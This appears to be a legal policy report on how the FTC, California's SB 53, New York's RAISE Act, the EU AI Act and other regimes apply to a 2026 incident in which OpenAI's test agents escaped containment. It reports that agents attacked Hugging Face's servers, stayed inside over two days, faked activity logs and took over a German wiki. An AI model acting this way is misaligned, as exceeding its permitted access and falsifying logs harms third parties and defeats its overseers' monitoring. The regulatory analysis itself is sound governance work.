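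The FTC was applying the unfairness test to data security long before AI agents existed. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let it sue a hotel company whose weak security had allowed hackers to steal customers' payment details. But in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court refused to enforce an order that required a medical laboratory to maintain a "reasonable" security programme, because the order did not specify what the laboratory had to do. An order requiring OpenAI to test its models "safely" could fail for the same reason. The FTC would have to specify measures such as network isolation and monitoring, and would need technical experts to get them right.

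The FTC's main weakness is its limited power to obtain fines and refunds. It generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can seek fines, now a little over $50,000 per violation, if a company breaks an earlier FTC order or certain rules, or knowingly does something the FTC has already condemned in a contested case against someone else. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the commission's quickest way to get refunds for consumers, so refunds now often require a longer administrative case.

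A first order can therefore carry no fine but expose a company to large penalties if it later breaks the order. Facebook accepted an FTC order on privacy in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken that order. If OpenAI or Anthropic accepted an order about agent testing, another escape that violated it could be very expensive.

CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and made similar demands of people at other AI companies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes in how it designs its models. By early December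 the FTC had not announced charges against either company.

The commission has said little about what containment it would consider adequate. In July it proposed a policy statement on AI and deception, which the National Law Review described as concerning companies that manipulate their systems' behaviour against consumers' expectations of objectivity and accuracy. That is a rather different problem from an agent breaking into another company's server.

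The FTC has also become more cautious about blaming developers when people misuse their tools. In 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. It set aside the resulting order in December 2025, partly because the complaint had not shown a violation of the law. A developer whose chatbot helped someone write ransomware could cite that decision in its defense, unless the developer had misled customers about its safeguards.

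### Suing after the fact

Suits like California's let judges and attorneys general make AI policy after the harm has happened, and the policy may differ from state to state. The UCL has no rules on how to isolate an AI agent, so a developer may learn that its precautions were inadequate only when a judge rules that they were. Most attorneys general are also elected, which gives them some reason to pursue famous companies over obscure ones with worse practices.

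States already differ in their approach. In June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, Florida sued OpenAI over harms to people who use ChatGPT. Its claims include gross negligence, product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance and unfair trade practices, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). The Florida Attorney General also seeks to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. Florida's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's usual maximum, but only for wilful violations. The National Law Review said companies face overlapping and sometimes conflicting legal theories, and warned that a startup following its home state's rules could unknowingly trigger duties in another state.

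Attorneys general can argue that general laws reach conduct that no AI statute covers. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, but California could still investigate and sue. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general from both parties warned AI companies about chatbots' interactions with children, without having to wait for each state to pass a chatbot law. Legislators are unlikely to predict every way an agent might cause trouble, so some enforcement after the fact is probably unavoidable.

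This answer works better for deception claims than for nuisance claims. A company can know in advance that it should not promise monitoring it doesn't carry out, and that duty is similar in every state. Under nuisance law, a company can't easily predict which test environment a court in San Francisco will later find unreasonable. A settlement with California might specify how OpenAI must isolate and monitor its agents, but it would not bind Anthropic or Meta.

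## What frontier AI regulators can do

California's suit against OpenAI depends partly on what the company told its customers, but frontier AI laws impose duties whether or not a company has promised anything. They mainly require companies to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models on August 2. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The US federal government still relies on voluntary arrangements.

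### Who does what under SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Operations used for fine-tuning and other later changes to the model count towards the total. "Large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, have the heaviest duties. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

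A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must cover models used only inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. This duty is fairly relevant to the Hugging Face attack in July, because the main model in the attack was an internal one. However, the state will learn little from these summaries if the company does little assessment.

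California's SB 53 splits the regulator's job among three offices. The Office of Emergency Services, which normally coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes, receives the incident reports and summaries. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The Department of Technology must start by January 1, 2027 to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The law does not give the emergency office power to inspect a company, demand its documents or fine it. If a report looked incomplete, the office could ask for more, but it would probably need the attorney general's help to compel an answer.

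Only large developers face the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, and a court must consider how serious the violation was. A smaller frontier developer must also report incidents but faces no SB 53 penalty if it doesn't, although the attorney general might try to use the Unfair Competition Law instead. A California Assembly analysis shows that late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to cases of actual harm.

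SB 53 gives no office the power to order a developer to stop a test or withdraw a model. Its predecessor, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS found no such "kill switch" in any of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

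| Kind of incident | What must have happened | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Somebody accessed, changed or copied a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury resulted | No known injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk came about, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Far below this scale |
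| Loss of control | The loss of control of a frontier model caused death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
| Deception of the developer | A model deceived its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such deception, in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Under the injury requirement, if a spy copied the weights of OpenAI's most capable model, the company would not have to report the theft as a weights incident unless somebody got hurt. By then, criminals beyond any regulator's reach might have the model. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision and models that evade their developer's control, which describes the July attack quite well. The casualty and damage thresholds apply to those too, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as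 damage.

SB 53's deception category requires no injury or damage. The law excludes evaluations only from that category, and only if they were designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED therefore overstated the law's limits when it reported that SB 53 covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

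Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the deception category in July and found every part of it uncertain. They wrote that the models might just have used all available means to solve the task, and that nobody had yet reported whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. Better evidence came in late August. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks much more like deception than exploiting an unexpected software flaw does, but it would still matter whether the agents were trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring or only to fool whatever was scoring the test.

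The state would have the most difficulty proving that the deception "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubted that an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries would qualify, and pointed out that most improvements in a model's abilities make the possible consequences of its actions more serious. The state could reply that the wording concerns risk, so the limited harm in this case does not settle the question. Hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on another company's servers and stayed inside for more than two days, which is at least some evidence that a worse attack is possible.

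California officials decided that OpenAI had no duty to report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", before METR published its findings about the logs. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but it doesn't explain why this attack fell outside the deception category. On the evidence now public, the attack was arguably reportable, and a court would not have to accept the office's view. The attorney general would probably still find it awkward to seek a penalty for failing to file a report that another state office had said was unnecessary.

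The deadline would also be disputed. The 15 days ended on August 4 if they are counted from July 20, when OpenAI's staff connected the agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI might argue that it discovered a *critical safety incident* only when somebody noticed the faked logs. Its public announcement on July 21 would probably not have met the reporting duty, because the act requires a report to the emergency office.

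### The 24-hour duty

If a developer finds that a critical safety incident has put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, SB 53 gives it only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which can be a police force or a public safety agency with jurisdiction. The law does not name the FBI or any other agency, so the developer has to choose. If an AI agent had deceived its developer, escaped and begun interfering with hospital equipment in another state, the FBI would be a sensible first call.

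This duty applies only after a critical safety incident has occurred. Suppose a developer finds, in a customer's chats, a credible plan to release a pathogen. The customer hasn't hurt anyone yet, and the model has neither escaped control nor deceived the developer. The plan fits none of the four categories of incident, so SB 53 doesn't require the developer to call anybody. The developer could still call the police under the emergency rule in federal privacy law.

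Most misuse of hosted models would fall into the same gap. A shooting like the one at Tumbler Ridge would not have been reportable if it had happened in California, even with proof that a chatbot helped, because eight deaths are well below the threshold for catastrophic harm. Legislators may have had good reasons for setting the threshold so high. A duty to report every dangerous customer would require companies to read and judge a great many private conversations, and SB 53 is mainly about the dangers of the models themselves. But with this threshold, police will rarely learn about an attack in progress from an SB 53 report.

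### What happens to a report

The report can be very short. The state's form must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed its own report. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

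The emergency office or the attorney general may, but does not have to, share an incident report with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The list does not include victims, local police or foreign governments, so California could have received a report about the breach of Australia's Medicare portal without the Australian government hearing about it. The sharing provision does not cover the summaries of risks from internal use, which the office must restrict to staff who need to see them. Arnold and Llerena found such limits confusing, because the federal government is the most likely to need information about unreleased models that affect national security.

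The public will learn even less, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the emergency office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting on January 1, 2027.

### Enforcing a company's own framework

The rest of SB 53 may be more useful to the attorney general. A large developer that breaks its published framework can face a penalty whether or not any incident was reportable. Bonta's office has already accused OpenAI of breaking its internal policies. If any of those policies were part of the published framework, the state could bring an SB 53 claim without showing that the agents deceived anyone.

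The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has made a similar argument about OpenAI's product releases. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported the group's view that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, and had not done so. That would be comparatively simple to prove, since the question is whether OpenAI published the assessments it promised. The weakness of this approach is that companies write their own frameworks, so a company can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less. A company that weakens its framework must at least publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

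State officials do not seem to know how well developers are complying. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers or violations to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the problem. Outside evaluators are not on this list, so the act probably would not protect the three safety employees whom OpenAI fired over alleged disclosures to evaluators, unless they had also told someone on the list.

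### Calls for wider reporting

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believed his earlier bill, the vetoed SB 1047, would have covered the attack.

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and failures of safety or security, even if nobody is harmed. They argue that the present deception test puts the steps in the wrong order, because a developer must work out whether a model was deceptive and whether the risk has grown before it knows if it must report, although officials need the report to find that out. They suggest that developers send a simple notice of urgent incidents first and a full report later, and cover less urgent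 incidents in periodic reports.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, likewise concludes that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The study describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own precautions and public bodies checking their claims. The first publicly known attack of its kind may not have triggered the law's reporting duty, which on this view would mean the duty is failing at its main purpose. But if developers had to report every agent that exceeded its instructions, an office that mostly deals with natural disasters could receive thousands of trivial reports and overlook the important one.

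### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, they bring the act close to SB 53, with identical requirements for frameworks and transparency reports and the same definition of catastrophic risk.

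New York's RAISE Act instead creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office can adopt rules to implement the act, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains, and it can enforce some provisions against large developers. The state attorney general can also enforce certain obligations, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The department already examines the companies it supervises and requires them to report many cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, so it has more relevant experience than an emergency office, though not necessarily more AI specialists.

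New York will also give frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The shorter deadline would have helped little in July. New York uses the same four categories of incident, so OpenAI would have had the same argument for not reporting, and it might not have known within three days whether its agents had faked any logs.

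The office's power to make rules may matter more. The office could require reports to explain how an agent escaped, when staff first noticed and which victims the company has told. It probably could not remove the injury requirement, because the legislature wrote that into the act.

AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act. Large developers must also file a disclosure with details of their business or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. A developer that ignored this duty for a year would owe $365,000, which is not much for a company with revenue above $500 million.

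AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the California and New York laws with a similar one in Illinois, SB 315. Arnold and Llerena found that SB 315 also defines critical safety incidents as California does. According to CSIS, Illinois requires developers to use third-party evaluators, while California and New York only require them to disclose whether they did. An outside evaluator might notice weak containment before an agent escapes if the developer lets it examine internal tests as well as finished products.

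### The European Commission's powers

Under the EU AI Act, only the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. National authorities enforce most of the rules on products that companies build with these models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". By default, these include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations.

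Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, and to evaluate a model itself or through independent experts if the documents are not enough. It can require the developer to reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can take the model off the EU market. In September, a journalist asked its spokesman Thomas Regnier about OpenAI's agents, and he said that the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

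Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it shows that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Negligence is much easier to show than the intent that American prosecutors must prove under the CFAA, and a careless test might well count as negligent. Developers can also be fined for giving the Commission incomplete or misleading information, so they would risk a fine by responding with blog posts and redacted messages, as California accuses OpenAI of doing.

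Even these powers might not have stopped the test in July. A recall removes a model from the EU market, and the main model in the attack was never on the market. The Commission could threaten to restrict the same company's released products, but it would have to justify the restriction by the risks those products pose. A recall would also do little about an open-weight model, because criminals could keep using copies they had already downloaded.

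### Serious incidents and the research exemption

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough to meet this definition, since the Act sets no threshold of 50 victims.

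The Act doesn't set deadlines in days for these reports, but the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, does. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The five-day category mentions cyberattacks, so it seems to include the one on Hugging Face.

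OpenAI has reported at least one smaller event, in which its agents took over a German wiki. The Commission confirmed in September that the company had filed a serious incident report about it. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, found the event hard to fit into the legal definition, since nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. The code may have encouraged OpenAI to file anyway, because it states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the Commission told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report about the RubyGems incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). Euractiv noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be.

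The code also covers near misses. According to Hennis, signatories must reassess their safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that risks are no longer acceptable, but they do not have to report each near miss. The duty to reassess might have applied to the escapes that OpenAI's staff noticed in May and June. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of SB 53 and the EU Act that found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to count. A company could therefore lose control of its agents dozens of times without filing a report, if each incident did little damage.

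Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied to OpenAI's test. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, pointed to this exemption and to the link between the reporting duty and market access. The argument for exemption is strong for the internal research model that drove most of the attack, since OpenAI never planned to sell it.

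The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and which Arnold and Llerena distinguish from the unreleased model. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI had duties under the Act for it and would have to argue that those duties did not extend to internal use. The exemption also does not cover testing in "real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so the agents' accidental escape into the real world may not count.

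Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The duty to report would then depend on details that have little to do with the danger, such as whether the company also sold the model it used in the test. Exempting research makes sense because developers should be able to find dangerous abilities without treating each test as a product launch, but that reason applies mainly to tests that stay inside the laboratory.

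The Commission is acting as though the Act applies. Its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the inquiry as the first test of how the Commission enforces these rules. If the Commission fines either company, the EU's courts may have to decide what the research exemption means.

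The Commission cannot arrest anyone or bring criminal charges. National police and prosecutors hold those powers, and Europol, the EU's police agency, helps them in cross-border cases. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise intentional unauthorised access to computer systems. After an attack that nobody ordered, a European prosecutor would therefore have much the same difficulty proving intent as an American one. The Commission may be able to fine the developer for negligence in that case, an option that SB 53 and the CFAA do not provide.

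### Voluntary federal arrangements

Before President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, his economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration might require new models to go through a process and be released only "after they've been proven safe", CSIS noted. Section 3 of the final order instead made early government access to designated models voluntary.

Section 3 does not require developers to report incidents, and it does not penalize those that choose not to participate. If government testers found a dangerous weakness in a model, they could tell the developer, but section 3 would not let them delay the release. The government would need another legal power, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in June. Export controls would be poorly suited to a test that a company runs with its own staff on its own computers.

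The Joint Commitment of September 2026 did not create an enforcer either. The FTC might bring a deception case against a company that publicly promised to follow a voluntary arrangement and then secretly ignored it, but a first offence would not normally lead to a fine.

These arrangements give the government information that a state office would struggle to get. The NSA can compare a model's capabilities with classified knowledge of real attacks, and developers may share more with testers who can't punish them. The information helps the government warn CISA and the FBI about what attackers will soon be able to do, but it is less useful when a developer refuses to take part or releases a model despite worrying test results.

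### Regulators without enforcement powers

Several other governments have set up bodies that can examine AI models but cannot make developers do anything. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions in August 2026, including the EU but not the United States or China. Of the nine bodies they classified as dedicated AI regulators, five had no enforcement powers: the UK's AI Security Institute and similar institutes in Canada, Germany, India and Australia.

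That figure needs some care because the governments concerned created these institutes for research and testing, and many people would not call them regulators. But the survey's other results support the same conclusion. Eleven of the jurisdictions had a body that evaluates models, and only the EU's AI Office could act on its findings. Of the 136 provisions on evaluating AI that the researchers counted, six were in binding law, and only two of those imposed a duty on the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea.

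An institute without legal powers can still be useful. The UK's AI Security Institute tests the models that companies choose to submit, and in July 2026 it published an account of nineteen occasions, across ten test runs, when agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Few companies have been as open about their own tests. The disclosure also shows that government testers can lose control of agents, so a regulator that runs dangerous evaluations needs someone to check its containment.

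Companies can also treat official advice as more binding than it legally is. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". American developers may read a White House request similarly, at least while they remember what happened to Anthropic's models in June. But this pressure depends on who is in government and how much a company needs their goodwill, and a foreign developer with few local customers can ignore it.

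### The regimes compared

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) | US federal (Executive Order 14409, section 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | Signed June 2, 2026 |
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Largely the same developers | Developers of general-purpose models; more duties for models with systemic risk | Developers that volunteer models the NSA director designates |
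| **Reportable incidents** | Four kinds, three of which require injury or catastrophic harm | The same four kinds | Death, serious harm, serious infrastructure disruption or breaches of fundamental rights law | None |
| **Who receives reports** | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office | Nobody |
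| **Deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | None |
| **Who enforces** | Attorney general | The new office and the attorney general | European Commission | Nobody |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
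| **Power to stop a model** | None in the act | None in the act | The Commission can remove it from the EU market | None in section 3; the government has used export controls |

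## When several agencies investigate the same event

By early December, several state attorneys general, the FTC and the European Commission were asking OpenAI about its agents, and California had already sued. Lawyers use the term "parallel proceedings" for investigations or cases that different authorities pursue at the same time over the same events, which are common in American law. Federal policy makes the FBI the lead agency for threat response in a significant cyberattack, but it has no rule on which agency, three months later, questions the company's engineers.

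### Shared evidence and second chances

Several agencies can demand the same log files without much conflict, because the company can give each one a copy. Interviewing the same witnesses is a bigger problem, because an engineer who gives four interviews will probably give four slightly different accounts, which a defence lawyer can exploit. Prosecutors may also want to keep an investigation quiet while an attorney general wants to publish what the company did.

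A civil agency can often give its files to prosecutors, but prosecutors generally need a judge's permission to give a civil agency documents they obtained through a grand jury. *Coordination of Parallel Criminal, Civil, Regulatory, and Administrative Proceedings*, a chapter of the Justice Department's manual, therefore tells prosecutors to consider other ways of gathering evidence. It also tells them to talk to civil and agency lawyers from the day a case arrives.

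Overlap is useful when prosecutors can't bring a case. If they decide not to charge someone because of doubts about intent or the burden of proof, under the manual they should confer with the government's civil lawyers, who can look for a violation of a civil statute. After an unprompted attack by an agent, prosecutors are likely to lack proof of intent. The instruction doesn't cover state attorneys general, but they need no referral and acted without one over Hugging Face. State attorneys general can also avoid some duplication by working together. The National Law Review noted that a single complaint or whistleblower can lead several of them to coordinate their inquiries.

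### Piling on

A company may have to pay several authorities for the same conduct. The Constitution offers limited protection, since a state and the federal government can both prosecute the same act, and each can also seek civil penalties. In 2018 Rod Rosenstein, then deputy attorney general, announced a policy against "piling on". Winston & Strawn's *Inside the New DOJ Policy on Coordinated Enforcement* quotes his concern that repeated penalties deprive a company of "certainty and finality" and hurt innocent employees, customers and investors.

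Under the policy, prosecutors may not use the threat of criminal charges to extract a larger civil payment. Different parts of the Justice Department must coordinate their penalties, and the department should try, "as appropriate", to account for what a company pays to state, local and foreign authorities. Prosecutors consider how bad the misconduct was, whether coordination would cause delay, and how promptly and fully the company disclosed the facts to the department itself.

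A company has to ask for this treatment. In *Guidance on Coordinating Corporate Resolution Penalties*, Galeotti (2025) told prosecutors in the department's Criminal Division that a company must raise the other investigation well before it settles with the other authority, and that prosecutors should check where the money will go. Suppose a developer owes a $100 million federal criminal fine and is paying a state $40 million over the same attack. With full credit, it would pay the department $60 million. But if the state's money goes into a general treasury while the federal fine would go to the Crime Victims Fund, Galeotti says prosecutors should generally give no credit. Without credit, the developer would pay $140 million in all.

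The policy binds only the Justice Department, not California or the European Commission, and a company can't enforce it in court. If federal prosecutors never bring a case against OpenAI, other authorities could impose several penalties on the company, and the policy wouldn't apply to any of those penalties.

### Reporting and the risk of prosecution

A developer that reports an incident may be handing over evidence against itself. The Justice Department tries to encourage such reports with leniency. As Covington's *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains, a company that voluntarily discloses a crime, cooperates fully and fixes the problem can expect the department not to prosecute, though it must give up its illegal profits. Aggravating factors, such as the seriousness of the offence, can still lead the department to prosecute.

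Federal prosecutors normally don't give a company credit for a report to another federal agency, a state body or a civil enforcer, although such a report "may qualify if appropriate under the circumstances", according to Baker McKenzie's *DOJ increases certainty for companies disclosing wrongdoing* (2026). A developer that reported an incident only to California's Office of Emergency Services might therefore get no credit, even though the office may pass the report to the federal government. A careful lawyer would probably advise the developer to tell the Justice Department at the same time, or to keep the state report very short.

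The company must also come forward before an investigation is imminent, and without an existing duty to tell the department. SB 53 requires reports to a state office, so a report to federal prosecutors would probably still count as voluntary. It might not if a federal law required developers to report incidents directly to the Justice Department. Covington's *DOJ Issues New Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies* (2023) raised this problem with an earlier policy for environmental crimes, noting that companies already have to report so many environmental violations that credit for volunteering them could be illusory.

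OpenAI would have had trouble qualifying in the Hugging Face case. A company qualifies only if the department does not already know of the misconduct, and Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement at least four days before OpenAI's staff linked it to their agents. OpenAI could argue that nobody in government yet knew whose agents they were, and that this was the important part.

Andrews, Lew and colleagues (2026) concluded that deciding whether to disclose remains complex even with the new incentives. Nobody has shown that fear of prosecution has stopped an AI developer from reporting an incident, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed incidents that outsiders might never have noticed. But at the time, no prosecutor had charged a developer over an agent's attack. A first indictment could make other companies' lawyers much more cautious about disclosing.

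In aviation, pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally can't use the reports to punish the people who sent them, and it waives certain penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar channel might have worked for the warning signs that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May, but it would have been little help once agents had broken into another company.

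### Aviation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes to find their causes, and it can't prosecute anyone. Under 49 U.S.C. § 1131, its investigation has priority over those of other federal agencies. Those agencies can take part in the investigation, but not in the board's decision about the probable cause.

The board must yield priority to the FBI if the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, finds that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an intentional criminal act may have caused the crash. The board can still continue its own investigation. Even before the Attorney General makes that finding, if a federal law enforcement agency tells the board that it suspects such an act, the board must make sure that evidence of the crime is preserved.

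Congress added these provisions in 2000, after a dispute over TWA Flight 800, which exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. The FBI suspected a bomb or a missile and took charge. The opening statement at a U.S. Senate hearing on the case expressed "much doubt" about the FBI's legal authority to lead. The FBI conducted more than 3,000 residue examinations and, after 16 months, found no evidence of a crime. The likely cause was a spark that ignited vapour in a nearly empty fuel tank.

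The arrangement slowed safety work. *ATF Report on TWA Flight 800*, from Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the NTSB had only a "bootleg" copy of a report on the crash by the ATF, the federal explosives agency. The NTSB therefore couldn't cite the report when pressing the FAA to make airlines act faster on the fuel tanks of other Boeing 747s. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Accused of Risking Safety in TWA 800 Case* quotes notes from the time accusing the FBI of "risking hundreds of lives". The FBI defended its investigation as one of its finest but said it had changed its policies to cooperate better.

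A handover can also be diplomatically awkward. EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed off Massachusetts in October 1999, and investigators soon began examining the crew. The NTSB prepared to transfer the case to the FBI, but Egypt objected to a criminal investigation, so the NTSB kept the lead and the FBI helped, according to the Los Angeles Times article *FBI Playing Key Role in EgyptAir Crash Inquiry*. A developer's home government might object in the same way if another country's police took over an inquiry into the developer's AI agents.

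The eCFR's *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records* requires an aircraft's operator to preserve the wreckage and all flight, maintenance and voice recordings until the board takes custody. The regulation reproduced by FindLaw gives the board the first right of access to the wreckage. Anyone who knowingly withholds part of a crashed aircraft without authority can go to prison for up to ten years.

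The NTSB also brings in organisations as "parties" to the investigation when their staff or products were involved. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, can supply engineers who understand a damaged part. The manufacturer could steer investigators away from its own mistakes, but without its help the board would often struggle to understand the part.

Section 1154 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code keeps National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports out of civil suits for damages, in order to separate finding causes from assigning blame. Lawyers disagree about how much of a report the law excludes. Cranfill Sumner's *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court* argues that the factual portions may be admissible, while Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a judge in Washington state who excluded a report despite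 that argument. Victims can still use other evidence, such as maintenance records obtained from the airline.

Criminal investigations can still discourage people from talking to the board. *Criminal*, a column in the pilots' magazine Flying, argued that the threat of charges diverts investigators from finding causes, and cited the treatment of a crew after a 2006 collision over Brazil. Section 1154 doesn't address that threat because it covers only suits for damages.

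### Securities

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can sue over securities fraud but can't bring criminal charges. Federal law lets it give its evidence to the Justice Department, and the two often investigate the same company at once. Neither agency has automatic priority, but the courts have set limits on how they may work together.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Kordel* (1970). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had gone to court to seize two products sold by Detroit Vital Foods, and it sent the company written questions as part of that civil case. It also warned the company and its executives that it was considering criminal charges. The company asked to postpone its answers, but a judge refused. A vice president answered the questions, and prosecutors later convicted both him and the company's president.

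The Court upheld the convictions. It held that a company has no right to refuse to answer on the ground that it might incriminate itself, and must find someone who can answer without personal risk. The vice president did have the right to refuse but never used it. The Court suggested that the result might differ if the government had brought the civil case solely to collect evidence for a prosecution, or had failed to tell the defendant that it was considering one. Judges can postpone a civil case until the criminal case ends.

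In *United States v. Stringer* (2008), a federal appeals court considered how much the government may conceal about a criminal investigation. The SEC had opened an investigation of FLIR Systems, a maker of infrared cameras, and met federal prosecutors about two weeks later. The prosecutors opened their own investigation but kept it secret for more than two years. They advised the SEC on how to question executives so that any lies would support criminal charges. An SEC lawyer asked the court reporters not to mention the prosecutor to the defence.

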